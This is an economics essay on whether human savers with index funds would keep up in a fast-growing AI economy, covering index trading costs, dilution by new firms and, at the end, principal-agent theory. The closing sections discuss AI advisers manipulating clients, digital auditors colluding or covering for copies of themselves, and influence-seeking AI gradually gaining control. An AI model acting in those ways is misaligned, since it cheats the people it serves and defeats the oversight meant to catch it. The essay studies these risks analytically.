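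In Sharpe's example, the researchers' income comes from other active investors, such as the impatient traders in Taiwan. If those investors all moved to index funds, the researchers would earn less and do less research. *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (Pedersen, 2018) describes what would happen if nobody did any research. Anyone could sell shares in a worthless company at any price, because every investor would buy a proportional slice without checking. After enough bankruptcies, investors would flee and even good companies would be unable to raise money. An index fund is therefore safe only while some other investors research the companies they buy.

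### Why index funds have to trade

Sharpe's proof assumes, in a footnote, that passive investors buy their shares before the period begins and sell them after it ends. Pedersen, a professor and a principal at AQR, a firm that sells active management, objects that passive investors have to trade during the period. Companies list for the first time, issue more shares, buy some back or leave the market, so an investor can't keep holding everything in proportion for long without trading.

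Someone who bought every listed American share in 1926, spent the dividends and never traded again would have owned only about 60 per cent of her original fraction of the market after ten years. Other people had put new money into companies in exchange for new shares, so her fraction could fall without making her poorer. In an interview on the Rational Reminder podcast, *Do Index Funds Incur Adverse Selection Costs?*, Sammon describes a simulated fund that started in 1980 and never updated its holdings. It missed Apple and Amazon, but its total return was nearly the same as that of a fund that updated often.

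An investor who wants to keep her fraction of the market has to trade more. Pedersen calculates that holding all listed American shares in proportion meant an average turnover of 7.6 per cent a year between 1926 and 2015, although some of that came from mergers that may not have required a trade. The figure for bonds is higher, at about 20 per cent, because bonds mature and borrowers issue new ones.

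Better-informed investors can profit from this trading. Suppose index funds own half the market, so they ask for half the shares in every initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public. Two companies each offer 100 shares at $10. Informed investors know that the first company's shares are worth $12 and the second's $8.

| | Good company | Bad company |
|---|---|---|
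| True value of a share | $12 | $8 |
| Shares the funds ask for | 50 | 50 |
| Shares they get at $10 | 25, because informed investors also want them | 50, because informed investors stay away |
| Gain or loss on those shares | +$50 | −$100 |

The offer prices are right on average, but the funds lose $50. They then have to buy the other 25 shares of the good company at $12.

Many index funds don't buy shares in the initial offering, but wait until trading has begun. By then, the average American IPO share has usually risen by 10 to 20 per cent. New listings make up about 1.2 per cent of the market each year, so Pedersen estimates that buying late costs passive investors about 0.18 per cent a year compared with informed buyers. Further share sales by listed companies cost them about 0.06 per cent. He still calls the low-cost index fund one of the most investor-friendly inventions in finance,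 and notes that the average active mutual fund has charged at least as much in fees as it added in returns.

### Trading against the company itself

Managers usually know more about their company than investors do. They tend to sell new shares when they think the price is high and buy shares back when they think it is low. Index funds have to buy in the first case and sell in the second to keep their holdings in proportion to the index. Sammon gives the example of GameStop, a chain of video game shops whose share price soared when excited small investors bought in. When the price is high, it is a good time for a company to issue shares, which index funds then have to buy.

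Sammon and Shim estimate that such trades reduce the returns of American indices by 0.46 to 0.69 per cent a year, according to Alpha Architect's summary of the version published in 2026. This cost doesn't appear in a fund's reports, which compare the fund with its index. The index also adds the new shares at the high price, so a fund can match it perfectly even when it overpays for them.

Elm Wealth, an investment firm, rejects a similar estimate, of 0.5 to 0.7 per cent, from another study that Sammon co-wrote. Its *Mega IPOs and Index Fund Mechanics* (2026) argues that a large index fund with turnover of 2 per cent would have to lose an implausible 25 to 35 per cent on every dollar it traded. However, the turnover that American mutual funds report counts only their purchases or their sales, whichever is smaller. Sammon puts the total at 8 to 10 per cent. At that rate, his and Shim's estimate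 implies a loss of about 5 to 9 per cent on each dollar traded, which is still high but easier to believe when the seller is the company itself.

Part of the measured cost may also come from the kind of company that issues shares. These companies are often fast-growing and unprofitable, and the shares of such companies have done badly over long periods. An investor who avoided them would hold a different mix of risks.

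Funds could avoid much of the cost by waiting. In an earlier version of the study, updating an index once a year instead of every quarter raised returns by an average of 0.25 percentage points a year, though the benefit ranged from −0.02 to 0.51 points by decade. Robert Arnott and colleagues found in 2023 that companies dropped from the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, beat those that replaced them by an average of 22 per cent over the following year. *The Active Side of Indexing* (Arnott and Wu, 2026) proposes small rule changes to stop funds from buying high and selling low.

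Fund managers have little reason to wait, because investors judge them by how closely they match the index. Some told Sammon that they would lose their jobs if they fell behind the index by 0.05 per cent. A fund that waited a year would have trailed by about 0.2 per cent in 1999, when technology shares were rising fast, before doing better in each of the next three years.

### What changes to the list cost

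When a company joins an index, every fund that tracks the index tries to buy its shares at the same moment, usually at the close of trading. Other traders buy first and sell to the funds at a higher price. Greenwood and Sammon (2025), in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, found that in the 1990s a share joining the S&P 500 gained an average of 7.4 per cent more than the market. Over the past decade, that extra gain averaged less than 1 per cent, even though index funds had grown much larger. It probably shrank partly because more traders now compete to predict index changes and supply the shares.

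Estimates of the yearly cost still vary widely. Pedersen cites a 2011 study by Antti Petajisto that gives a lower bound, and Mellon's *Market Observations* cites a newer analysis.

| Source | Index | Yearly cost | Cost on savings of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petajisto | S&P 500 | 0.21–0.28% | $210–$280 |
| Petajisto | Russell 2000 (smaller companies) | 0.38–0.77% | $380–$770 |
| Analysis cited by Mellon | S&P 500 | about 0.05% | $50 |
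| Analysis cited by Mellon | Small companies | about 1.5% | $1,500 |
| Sammon and Shim | Various American indices | 0.46–0.69% | $460–$690 |

These studies don't all measure the same thing. Petajisto counts price movements around changes to the index, while Sammon and Shim also count poor returns in the months after a company issues shares. Their figure is higher, but it is still less than a fifth of what individual investors in Taiwan lost by trading.

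### Fast entry for very large companies

In 2026 several index providers had to decide how soon funds should buy companies that were already enormous when they listed. Nasdaq (2026), which runs both a stock exchange and the Nasdaq-100 index of large companies listed on it, chose speed. Its new rules took effect on 1 May:

- After a company's seventh day of trading, Nasdaq compares its total value with those of the companies in the index. If it would rank in the top 40, it normally joins after 15 trading days. Newcomers previously had to wait at least three months.
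- A company no longer needs to have at least 10 per cent of its shares available for public trading, a requirement that Nasdaq had introduced only in 2024.
- To limit the weight of companies with few available shares, Nasdaq counts at most three times the number available.

Even with the limit, funds can end up competing for scarce shares. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion makes 5 per cent of its shares available to the public. Those shares are worth $50 billion, but the company's weight in the index is based on $150 billion. If index funds own 3 per cent of the counted value of every company, they have to buy $4.5 billion of this company's shares, which is 9 per cent of those available.

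On 4 June, by contrast, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) rejected proposals to cut the S&P 500's waiting period from 12 months to six and to exempt very large companies from the index's tests of profits and available shares. But it relaxed the rule on available shares for its total-market indices, where a very large IPO can now join with five business days' notice. FTSE Russell, another big index provider, also adopted faster entry, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

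Companies had lobbied for these changes. Before its IPO, advisers to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, asked Nasdaq and other index providers for quicker entry to their indexes, according to a Reuters report cited in The Deep Dive's *Did Nasdaq Rewrite Its Index Rules for SpaceX?*. The Rio Times mentions reports that SpaceX made early entry a condition of listing on Nasdaq instead of the New York Stock Exchange. Exchanges compete for listings, so Nasdaq had a reason to please SpaceX that was unrelated to the interests of index fund owners.

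Anyone who owns the shares before the funds have to buy them can gain. Chris Murray and Sammon studied the indices that many of Vanguard's funds track. These indices already admitted large IPOs within days. Mellon reports that shares admitted this quickly rose about 5 per cent more than expected before they joined, then lost most of that gain in the following weeks.

The loss to each saver is small. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports that more than $800 billion tracks the Nasdaq-100. If funds overpay by 5 per cent for $6 billion of shares, they lose $300 million, or about $38 for each $100,000 invested. Elm Wealth (2026) calculated that $280 billion of giant IPOs would be 0.4 per cent of the American market and would at worst cost broad index funds about 0.2 per cent. The funds would have to lose half of what they paid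 for the shares to lose that much.

### If faster minds set every price

Faster minds would probably make some of these losses smaller. They could predict changes to an index further ahead and compete harder to supply the shares, so the price would jump less when funds had to buy. If outside analysts understood companies as well as their managers did, companies would also find it harder to sell overpriced shares. But a company run by digital minds might have secrets that no outsider could work out, and could time its share sales better than human managers do.

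Retirees could lose more on each sale in Hanson's economy than they do today, although they could still limit how much they sold. Today, they can sell to younger savers who also hold index funds, and neither side needs to know much. In Hanson's economy, all humans retire at about the same time, so nearly all of them would be selling, and the buyers would be digital minds. Pedersen notes that when passive investors all want to sell, prices have to fall enough to attract active ones.

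An investor can't limit how much her index fund trades. That depends on how often companies list, merge and issue shares, and in a faster economy they might do so far more often per calendar year. The table applies Sammon and Shim's estimate to an economy that doubles every month for a year. In the first row, changes to the index keep pace with growth, so each doubling brings as much trading as 15 years does now. In the second, they keep pace with the subjective time of ems who run at 1,000 times human speed.

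| Changes to the index keep pace with | Equivalent years of today's trading costs | Fraction of original share left | Wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 180 | 29–44% | 1,200–1,800 times |
| Em time | 1,000 | 0.1–1% | 4–41 times |

The second row is probably too pessimistic, because companies that grew by only 0.8 per cent per subjective year would need less new money than companies do today. In both cases, the saver becomes much richer but owns a smaller share. In an economy that grew slowly while its companies changed at em speed, the same costs would wipe out almost all of her savings, even if she never sold any stock herself.

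A fund could cut these costs by updating its list less often. But a year-old list would omit every company founded since. The next section covers how much that would matter.

### Who writes the list, and who runs the fund?

An index fund is easier to check than most investments because the list of shares it should hold is public. An independent program could compare that list with the custodian's records every day and detect missing shares. This would show whether the manager had followed the list, but not whether the list was any good.

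Clever traders could also exploit the rules. Nasdaq ranks a new company by its share price multiplied by all of its shares, including those that nobody can trade. If only 5 per cent can be traded, each extra dollar in the value of those shares adds $20 to the total. A trader who already owned some could push up the price on the seventh day, get the company into the index and sell to the funds. This would resemble the scheme that SEBI alleges Jane Street used in India. It would be harder to do if Nasdaq used an average price over several months.

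Index providers don't rely entirely on fixed rules. When insiders become free to sell their shares after an IPO, S&P Dow Jones Indices can choose to count those shares gradually towards the company's weight in an index. That can protect funds from having to buy everything at once, but it also makes savers depend on the judgement of its index committee. If digital minds sat on such committees, a company that wanted early entry to an index would have good reason to try to influence them.

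A saver can reduce this risk by splitting her money between funds that follow different providers' lists. If one provider admits an overpriced company early and another makes it wait a year, only part of her savings goes into it at the inflated price.

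## Would an index fund keep pace with an economy growing through new firms?

An index fund can buy shares in a company only after it goes public. By then, the founders, the first employees and a few early investors may already have made most of the money. Savers lose little from this when most profits come from companies they already own. But if digital minds kept founding companies that replaced the old ones, savers could own shares in every public company and still miss much of the growth.

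One reader of Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay about wealth after AI replaces workers, predicts in a comment that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero. The reader relies on the blogger Beren's argument that rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, and that the owners of the old kinds can't easily buy a share of everything new.

### Landowners in the age of factories

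Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was land, and a small class of landowners held most of it. Industrialists overtook them within a century or two, in many countries without violence. Landowners had seemed well placed to own the new factories, canals and railways too, because these needed huge investments.

A landowner knew roughly what a field would yield, but had no experience judging steel mills. The best mills were often not for sale anyway. An industrialist could borrow a little money to buy one mill, use its profits to buy a second, and never need to sell shares.

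Landowners also failed to capture the value other people created on their land. Suppose a tenant farmer makes £100 a year from a field after his costs. The landlord knows this and charges nearly £100 in rent. A factory on the same field would make £1,000, but the landlord doesn't know that, and the industrialist can rent a neighbour's field for £120. The industrialist keeps £880 a year and invests it.

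A digital mind that could own property might rent computers from a human-owned company at the market price, earn far more than the rent, and use the difference to start its own companies. Human savers would then own a shrinking share of the economy, even though their company received a fair rent.

Many descendants of the old landowners are still rich, but counting only the families that kept their estates overstates how well landowners did as a group. Even heirs who lost their estates live longer and more comfortably than their ancestors did. So the history is better evidence that human savers would own a smaller share than that they would become poorer.

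Landowners also had no index funds. A landowner who had sold half his land and bought a few shares in every new company that offered them would have kept up better with the economy, though he would still have missed the mills that never sold shares.

A stronger objection is that the industrialists worked for themselves. If a landowner could have hired equally capable people who wanted only to make him rich, the new technology would not have put him at a disadvantage. Human savers would be in that landowner's position if digital minds founded and ran companies faithfully on their behalf. Later sections cover whether they would.

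### A leak of 1 per cent

If human owners lose 1 per cent of their share of all wealth each time the economy doubles, their share halves after 69 doublings. That takes less than six years in Hanson's economy, which doubles every month, and about a thousand years at the industrial economy's rate of one doubling every 15 years.

If the owners lose 1 per cent of their share each time the economy doubles, their wealth multiplies by 2 × 0.99 = 1.98. If they lose a fraction L, it multiplies by 2(1 − L), so they become poorer only if they lose more than half their share at each doubling. At a loss of 1 per cent per doubling, their share would take 69 doublings to halve. Growth would probably stop long before then, because the economy would have to become about 600 billion billion times as large.

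How much humans keep also depends on whether newcomers take a share of the whole economy or only of its growth. Suppose humans own an entire economy worth $100, which then grows to $200. If newcomers take 1 per cent of the whole economy, they end up with $2. If they take 1 per cent of the growth, they end up with $1. Even if they take all the growth, humans still have their $100, although their share of the economy has halved.

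For humans to become poorer, the old capital also has to lose value. Suppose new machines make half of the original $100 worthless. The economy then needs $150 of new capital to reach $200. If newcomers own 80 per cent of that, humans have $50 of old capital and $30 of new capital, or $80 in all.

If a fraction d of the old capital becomes worthless each time the economy doubles, and newcomers own a fraction f of the new capital, human wealth multiplies by 2 − f(1 + d). The table shows the result after 12 doublings, which take a year in Hanson's economy.

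| Old capital that becomes worthless at each doubling | Newcomers' part of the new capital | Human wealth after 12 doublings | Human share after 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3,900 times the start | 94% |
| None | 50% | 130 times | 3% |
| None | 100% | Unchanged | 0.02% |
| Half | 50% | 15 times | 0.4% |
| Half | 80% | 7% of the start | 0.002% |

A small leak would therefore do savers little harm in a single year. The danger is that newcomers could own most of the new capital while the old capital quickly becomes obsolete.

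### The 2 per cent gap

History gives some idea of the size of these effects. *Earnings Growth* (Bernstein and Arnott, 2003) compared economic growth with the growth of dividends per share in 16 countries over the twentieth century. The table gives average yearly rates after inflation.

| | Economic growth | Growth of dividends per share | Total return with dividends reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
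| United States | 3.3% | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Seven countries with little war damage, including the United States | 3.0% | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Nine countries with heavy war damage | 2.7% | −1.4% | 4.0% |

In countries that escaped heavy damage, dividends per share grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy. Total profits kept pace with the American economy, but they were divided among more and more shares as new companies listed and existing companies issued new shares. By the end of 2001, there were about 5.5 American shares for every one in 1926, after adjusting for share splits.

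An American family that spent all its dividends would have had about 1.8 times its original dividend income after a century, while the economy grew roughly 26-fold. The family's share of the economy would have fallen to about 7 per cent of its original level, shrinking by about 43 per cent each time the economy doubled. That is close to 50 per cent, the rate above which the family's income would have fallen.

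But companies got money in return for their new shares, so most of this gap was not a loss to newcomers. A family that reinvested its dividends could buy its part of the new shares. By Bernstein and Arnott's figures, total returns beat economic growth in 14 of the 16 countries, equalled it in Japan and fell slightly short in Italy. Taxes, fees and living expenses would have reduced those returns.

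Living expenses would matter less in an economy that doubled every month. A retiree with substantial savings could live very well on a tiny part of her returns and reinvest the rest. Someone with only a few hundred dollars might have to spend everything before growth made her rich.

The economies of the countries damaged by war recovered and grew almost as fast as the others, but companies had to raise so much new money to rebuild that the old shareholders were left with a much smaller stake. Bernstein and Arnott suggest that rapid technological change could also destroy the value of factories "as surely as bombs and bullets". They were arguing against the enthusiasm for technology shares in the 1990s, and their data show the effects of war, not of a technological revolution. But if digital minds made most existing factories and software obsolete within months, the war-damaged countries might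 be a better guide than the others to how existing shareholders would fare.

### Displacement risk

Owning many companies can protect a saver against the failure of one, but it works less well if new companies take business from all the existing ones at once. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (2012) called this danger displacement risk in *Displacement risk and asset returns*. In their model, innovation lowers the profits of existing companies and makes older workers' skills less valuable, while the gains go to a younger generation of innovators.

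Investors would like to insure themselves by buying part of the innovators' future profits, but they can't buy shares today in a company that won't exist until 2040. Because they can't get rid of the risk, they hold shares only if they expect a higher return. Gârleanu and colleagues estimated the risk by comparing how much households of different generations spent, and found support for the model.

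Using share indices instead, Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015) later found in *Drifting apart* that dividends per share of the S&P 500 grew about 2 per cent a year more slowly than total American dividends, largely because new companies kept entering the index. For example, if total dividends grow by 3 per cent and new companies pay 2 per cent of the new total, dividends from the old companies grow by about 1 per cent.

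In this version of the model, a lucky few receive valuable new companies and everyone else loses a little. The study estimates that about a third of the extra return on American shares over safe assets between 1966 and 2012 compensated investors for displacement risk. So if shares beat safe assets by 6 percentage points a year, about 2 points would make up for the growth investors expected to miss. The estimate is imprecise, and it covers a period when displacement was slow. If digital minds founded far more successful companies than investors had expected, past returns would not have compensated savers enough for the loss.

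A fund that used a year-old list of companies, as the previous section suggested it might do to save trading costs, would also lose protection against displacement risk. Suppose an old company and a newly listed rival are each worth $100. If the rival succeeds, it will be worth $140 and the old company $60. If it fails, the values will be reversed. If both outcomes are equally likely, an investor with $100 will end up with $100 on average whether she buys only the old company or splits her money equally between the two. But splitting it guarantees her $100, while holding only the old company could leave her with $60.

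As long as new companies list at fair prices, an out-of-date list therefore raises a fund's risk more than it lowers its expected return. That fits the good returns of Sammon's simulated fund that never updated its holdings. But if the economy doubled 12 times in a year, every company on a year-old list could have lost out to newer ones.

### AI shares as insurance

A saver might buy extra shares in AI companies if they are likely to displace other companies. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, explores this idea in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). AI agents wrote most of the paper from his outline.

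In the paper's main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50 per cent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 per cent less. Dividends from AI shares rise to 3.2 times their old level, and dividends from other shares to 1.2 times. AI shares pay best when the household most needs the money, so the household is willing to pay more for them.

If the chance of such a leap is 1 per cent a year, and there is no risk of human extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares 13.3 times. A saver with $10,000 would then face this choice:

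| | Yearly dividends before the leap | Yearly dividends after the leap |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 in AI shares | $377 | $1,208 |
| $10,000 in other shares | $752 | $902 |

This insurance is expensive because the saver gives up half her income for as long as the leap doesn't come. It also protects her only partly. Founders' stakes and shares in unlisted AI companies would protect her better, but she can't buy them in the model.

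Chen's model doesn't test the dilution argument directly, because no new companies enter the market and public shares as a whole keep pace with the economy. The household falls behind mainly because it loses income from work, so a retiree would need less of this insurance.

She would also have to choose the right AI companies. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that IBM gained surprisingly little from the computing revolution, as did Yahoo from the internet. The essay argues for index funds because the possible gains are so large that it would be foolish to risk missing them by trying to pick winners.

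### Anthropic before the public could buy

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at a value of roughly $1.5 trillion. Private investors had valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026), so its value had grown about 24-fold in twenty months. Those investors made only about 15 times their money, probably because Anthropic had since diluted their stakes by issuing many new shares to staff and later investors.

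*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives the prices that other people paid. The second figure in the table is an estimate based on the 15-fold gain.

| Buyer | Price of one share |
|---|---|
| Employees with share options, on average | $2.91 |
| Private investors in March 2025 | about $6 |
| Buyers in the public offering | $83 |
| First buyers on the open market | $111.50 |

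Most Americans couldn't buy at either of the first two prices. Ordinary retirement accounts would get shares later still, as index funds added the company over time (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). Most professional investors missed the early growth too. Only a handful of venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, held stakes worth more than ten times what they had paid (Terrats, 2026, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*). One of them, Sound Ventures, had turned $435 million into about $7 billion.

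Even the public offering favoured investors who could buy shares at the $83 offer price. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, a gain of about $14 billion on the $81.3 billion those investors paid. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*, reports that the IPO expert Jay Ritter estimates the gain at roughly $20 billion.

For a saver with an index fund, the missed growth was smaller than it might appear from these figures. The Anthropic shares that existed in March 2025 gained roughly $860 billion by the time of the listing. That is about 1.2 per cent of the value of the American stock market, which was around $70 trillion by Elm Wealth's figures. If her fund had been able to buy its proportional part of Anthropic in March 2025, she would have been richer by about that percentage 20 months later.

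Her true loss was smaller still. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had both invested in Anthropic before it listed, so she already owned a little of it through them. A fund that bought every promising private company would also have bought many that failed. But if many companies grew like Anthropic before listing, the missed gains would add up.

Savers who buy when a company lists can miss its early growth and then overpay for what is left. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within about a week, then reached a new high of $123.20 by early December. Terrats, whose company sells software to venture firms, notes that 11 of the 15 biggest American IPOs since 2006 were below their offer price after a year.

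### Why companies stay private

Companies used to list much earlier in their growth. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the best private companies can now raise huge sums and let insiders sell shares without listing. Mutual funds are among the investors in these companies, so some ordinary savers do get a small stake in them.

Trammell and Patel call this trend the "privatization of returns". They calculate that private firms' share of American non-financial corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. One cause is that more of a company's value now lies in ideas and software. An outsider can count a company's lorries but can't easily judge a secret algorithm, and publishing it would help competitors. Large investors can inspect it in private, but small investors can't, so they offer less, as buyers of used cars do in Akerlof's example.

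Trammell and Patel think that growing inequality could strengthen the trend. Companies put up with the cost of listing because listing gives them access to many more investors. If a few people owned almost everything, companies would have little reason to list just to reach "everyone else's nickels".

AI could also reverse it. Trammell and Patel note that AI might make ideas easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool. For example, thousands of savers could jointly send a digital mind to inspect a company's secrets. It could report only what the company was worth and then delete everything else it had learned, whereas a human inspector would remember it. Both sides would still have to trust the digital mind.

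Two studies connect private companies with rising inequality in the United States. Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026), in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality*, estimate that rich people's unusually high returns on early-stage investments explain 26 per cent of the growth in the richest 0.5 per cent's share of wealth between 2010 and 2022. *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* finds that private firms' share of the value of patented inventions, after research costs, rose from 16.5 per cent in 1979 to 38.9 per cent in 2015. The richest 1 per cent's share of wealth rose almost in parallel, but this is weak evidence on its own, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will appear closely related.

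The growth that savers miss depends on how much the economy grows while a company is private. If ems running at 1,000 times human speed needed ten subjective years to build a company, it could list after less than four days, during which an economy that doubled monthly would grow by about 9 per cent. But if human officials took a month to approve the listing, the economy would double before savers could invest.

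### Who would own the new companies?

American securities rules generally let only rich individuals invest in private companies, according to *Private Capital Markets and Inequality*, an interview about Gocmen and colleagues' research of the same title. When these rules exclude a saver, even a good adviser can't help her invest.

This barrier need not favour digital minds over humans. Digital minds would probably find it at least as hard to qualify as investors, and a rich human with a digital adviser could invest as quickly and as well as a digital mind. On this view, the gains would go to a few humans at the expense of other humans and most digital minds.

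But some digital minds wouldn't need to qualify, because they would work inside the new companies and might receive shares as founders or staff. They could then copy themselves and use their gains to start more companies. A human with the same access and equally good digital help could expand just as fast, so the digital minds would pull ahead only if they got access more often or if human investors' digital helpers were less faithful or less able.

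Whether humans as a group lose their share therefore depends largely on who owns the founders. Trammell and Patel expect founders to be "pieces of capital" that people own and pass down to their heirs. The founders' gains would then go to their owners, as Caplan expects in an em economy, and would all stay with humans. If founders owned themselves, as Hanson's ems can, they could keep a large part of every company they started.

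The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Trammell and Patel assume humans will remain the main owners. He argues that if the law let AIs own property, they would end up with all the capital, because the best returns would go to AIs whose task was to earn them. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes an opposing argument that everyone will have equally good AI advisers and earn the same return, so shares of wealth will stay roughly fixed. That argument works only if everyone can buy the same investments, which is not yet possible.

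Even if humans owned the digital founders, most savers wouldn't necessarily benefit. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the public shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 per cent, according to Trammell and Patel. Ownership of private companies is even more concentrated. A retired nurse with an index fund would miss the same early growth whether it went to a digital founder or to a billionaire who owned one.

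## Does a cleverer manager take more from the people whose money it manages?

A saver who can't judge a contract or a private company can hire somebody who can. If digital minds did this work, her adviser could be as fast and clever as the traders on the other side. But she would depend on an adviser that knew far more than she did about what it was doing with her money. Even the owner of an index fund has this problem, because somebody has to run the companies in the fund.

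Economists call the manager an agent and the saver a principal. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the cost of using an agent into three parts, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises. Suppose a woman with $1 million hires a manager. Each year she pays an auditor $2,000 to check on him, and he pays $1,000 for insurance that would compensate her if he stole. He also makes some choices that suit him better than her, which cost her $5,000. The total agency cost is $8,000 a year.

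Agency rent is what an agent earns beyond its cost because the client can't see everything the agent knows and does. If a manager would do the job for $6,000 under perfect supervision, but his client has to pay him $9,000, his rent is $3,000. The client can also lose much more than the manager gains. If he moves her money into a poor fund to earn a $100 commission, he may cost her $1,000.

### What it takes to keep an agent honest

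Suppose an agent can gain 10 by cheating, and the client finds out with probability p. If the agent loses L when caught, its average gain from cheating is 10 − pL, so it stays honest only if L is at least 10/p.

| Chance that the client finds out | Least that discovery must cost the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |

A client can make discovery costly for the agent by demanding a bond, a deposit that the agent loses if caught. An honest agent gets the deposit back, so it earns no rent. But the bond needed can be impossibly large. If a manager could take $10,000 from a $1 million account with a 1 in 100 chance of discovery, the bond would have to be $1 million, as much as the whole account. A digital mind that owned nothing couldn't pay any bond, though a company that owned it might be able to.

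The client can instead pay the agent more than it could earn elsewhere, so that the agent has a good job to lose. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* (2017) explains that Gary Becker and George Stigler analysed this method in 1974 for police and auditors who might take bribes. The extra pay is a rent, and *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* mentions theories in which firms pay it to employees they can't fully watch.

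A small premium can keep an agent honest if the job lasts. Suppose the agent can steal 10 from the client once a year, the job has no fixed end, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. A premium of 1 a year is then worth 20 today, which is enough to prevent the theft if the chance of discovery is 1 in 2. The client pays 1 a year to avoid losing 10. If the chance is 1 in 100, the premium has to be 50 a year, and the client would do better to put up with the theft or manage without an agent.

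*Providing Certainty* (2026) notes that in standard models, an agent that could lose an unlimited amount would earn no rent, but it also presents a different model in which such an agent does. In practice, the law limits punishments, and a bankrupt manager can't repay what he took.

### Fast auditors and friendly ones

A cleverer agent is more dangerous if it can hide its cheating better. A human who audited an em's work once a calendar year would have 1,000 subjective years of decisions to check, and would probably find very little of the cheating. An auditor as fast and clever as the em could follow every trade. If agents and auditors improved together, cheating might not become harder to detect.

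*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies clients who pay a company to do work with an AI model. The clients can't see which model the company uses, so it may be tempted to use a cheap one. If the client can afford an inspection that reveals the model, the temptation disappears. Testing the work more thoroughly also reduces what the company can gain.

Like the separate record-keepers described earlier, several auditors protect the client only if they are independent of one another. Ten copies of the same auditor may all miss the same cheating.

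Auditors may also side with the agent. Suppose an agent can gain 10 by cheating, with a 1 in 2 chance of discovery. It would lose 20 if the auditor reported it, but it can pay the auditor 5 to keep quiet. The bribe reduces its average loss from 10 to 2.50, so it gains 7.50 on average by cheating. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, conclude that a higher penalty for the original offence may not solve this problem, and that it may be worth spending money to detect and punish the bribery. Somebody else then has to watch the auditors. Digital minds that were copies of one another might cover for each other without a bribe.

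But copying can also help clients. Suppose a company runs 500 copies of one manager, each managing a different client's account. The company can gain 10 by cheating on any account, with a 1 in 100 chance that the client finds out. If only that client leaves, each account has to be worth at least 1,000 to the company to deter cheating. If all 500 clients leave as soon as one finds out, cheating on every account would almost certainly lose the company all of them, so each account has to be worth only about 10. This works only if clients share what they discover and can hire a different manager.

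### Hanson's rich child

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would help people pursue easily measured goals much more than hard-to-measure ones. He predicted that investors who wanted to do some good would have advisers "who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact". A saver's manager might similarly be better at producing impressive statements than at making her richer. Christiano also feared that influence-seeking AI systems would gradually gain control.

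Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a blog post from the same year. He thought it plausible that rents grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If a manager that earns a client $100 keeps $10 of it, one that earns her $1,000 might keep $100, which leaves her with $900 instead of $90. She would lose by hiring the better manager only if it kept more than $910.

Hanson also listed conditions that research has found to make agents harder to control. They include hidden information and actions, results that depend heavily on luck, impatience, agents with no close substitute, and agents who can easily coordinate. Intelligence isn't on his list. He pointed out that most economic models assume agents reason perfectly, and that agents in these models usually earn modest rents.

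He then asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, choosing advisers to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He saw no obvious reason why the child would do worse with cleverer advisers, and suspected the child would do better.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, answered by pointing to what happened to real child rulers. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his protector, who became Richard III, deposed him and then probably had him killed. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents in places where strong institutions punish betrayal, and that nobody can count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AIs.

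As Hanson objected, a few murdered kings don't show that cleverer advisers are worse on average. One reader of Armstrong's reply noted that advisers have deposed adult rulers too, so the useful question is whether child rulers lost their thrones more often than adults did, but neither side offered figures.

Edward lost his crown by force, whereas the question here is what happens to savers while the law is still enforced. But Armstrong's point also applies to hidden theft, because courts can't punish what nobody notices. A twelve-year-old can't check the accounts himself, so he is safe with cleverer advisers only if any theft is likely to be discovered, which depends on rival advisers, auditors and courts.

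Christiano had a different objection to the example. When a neighbouring king gets much cleverer advisers, the child has to rely more and more on his own advisers to compete, until he no longer understands what they are doing. A saver can avoid some of this pressure by holding an index fund, because she doesn't have to outwit anybody to earn the market's return.

### What the economic models leave out

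Christiano also argued that economists would usually treat a difference in intelligence as a difference in information. A client who can't work out what a clause means is much like one who has never seen it, and hidden information is on Hanson's own list. Hanson answered that only some kinds of information cause trouble, such as what the agent knows about its own ability and effort, and that clever agents needn't have more information of those kinds. He added that a few models pair a less rational client with a perfectly rational agent, and they don't produce huge extra rents.

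In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched for models in which the client could be less rational than the agent, and asked several specialists in contract theory. They found only two papers with such models. Nearly all models assume that the client knows every action the agent could take, even if she can't see which one it chooses. A client who understands her situation that well would never hire an agent that left her worse off than she would be without one.

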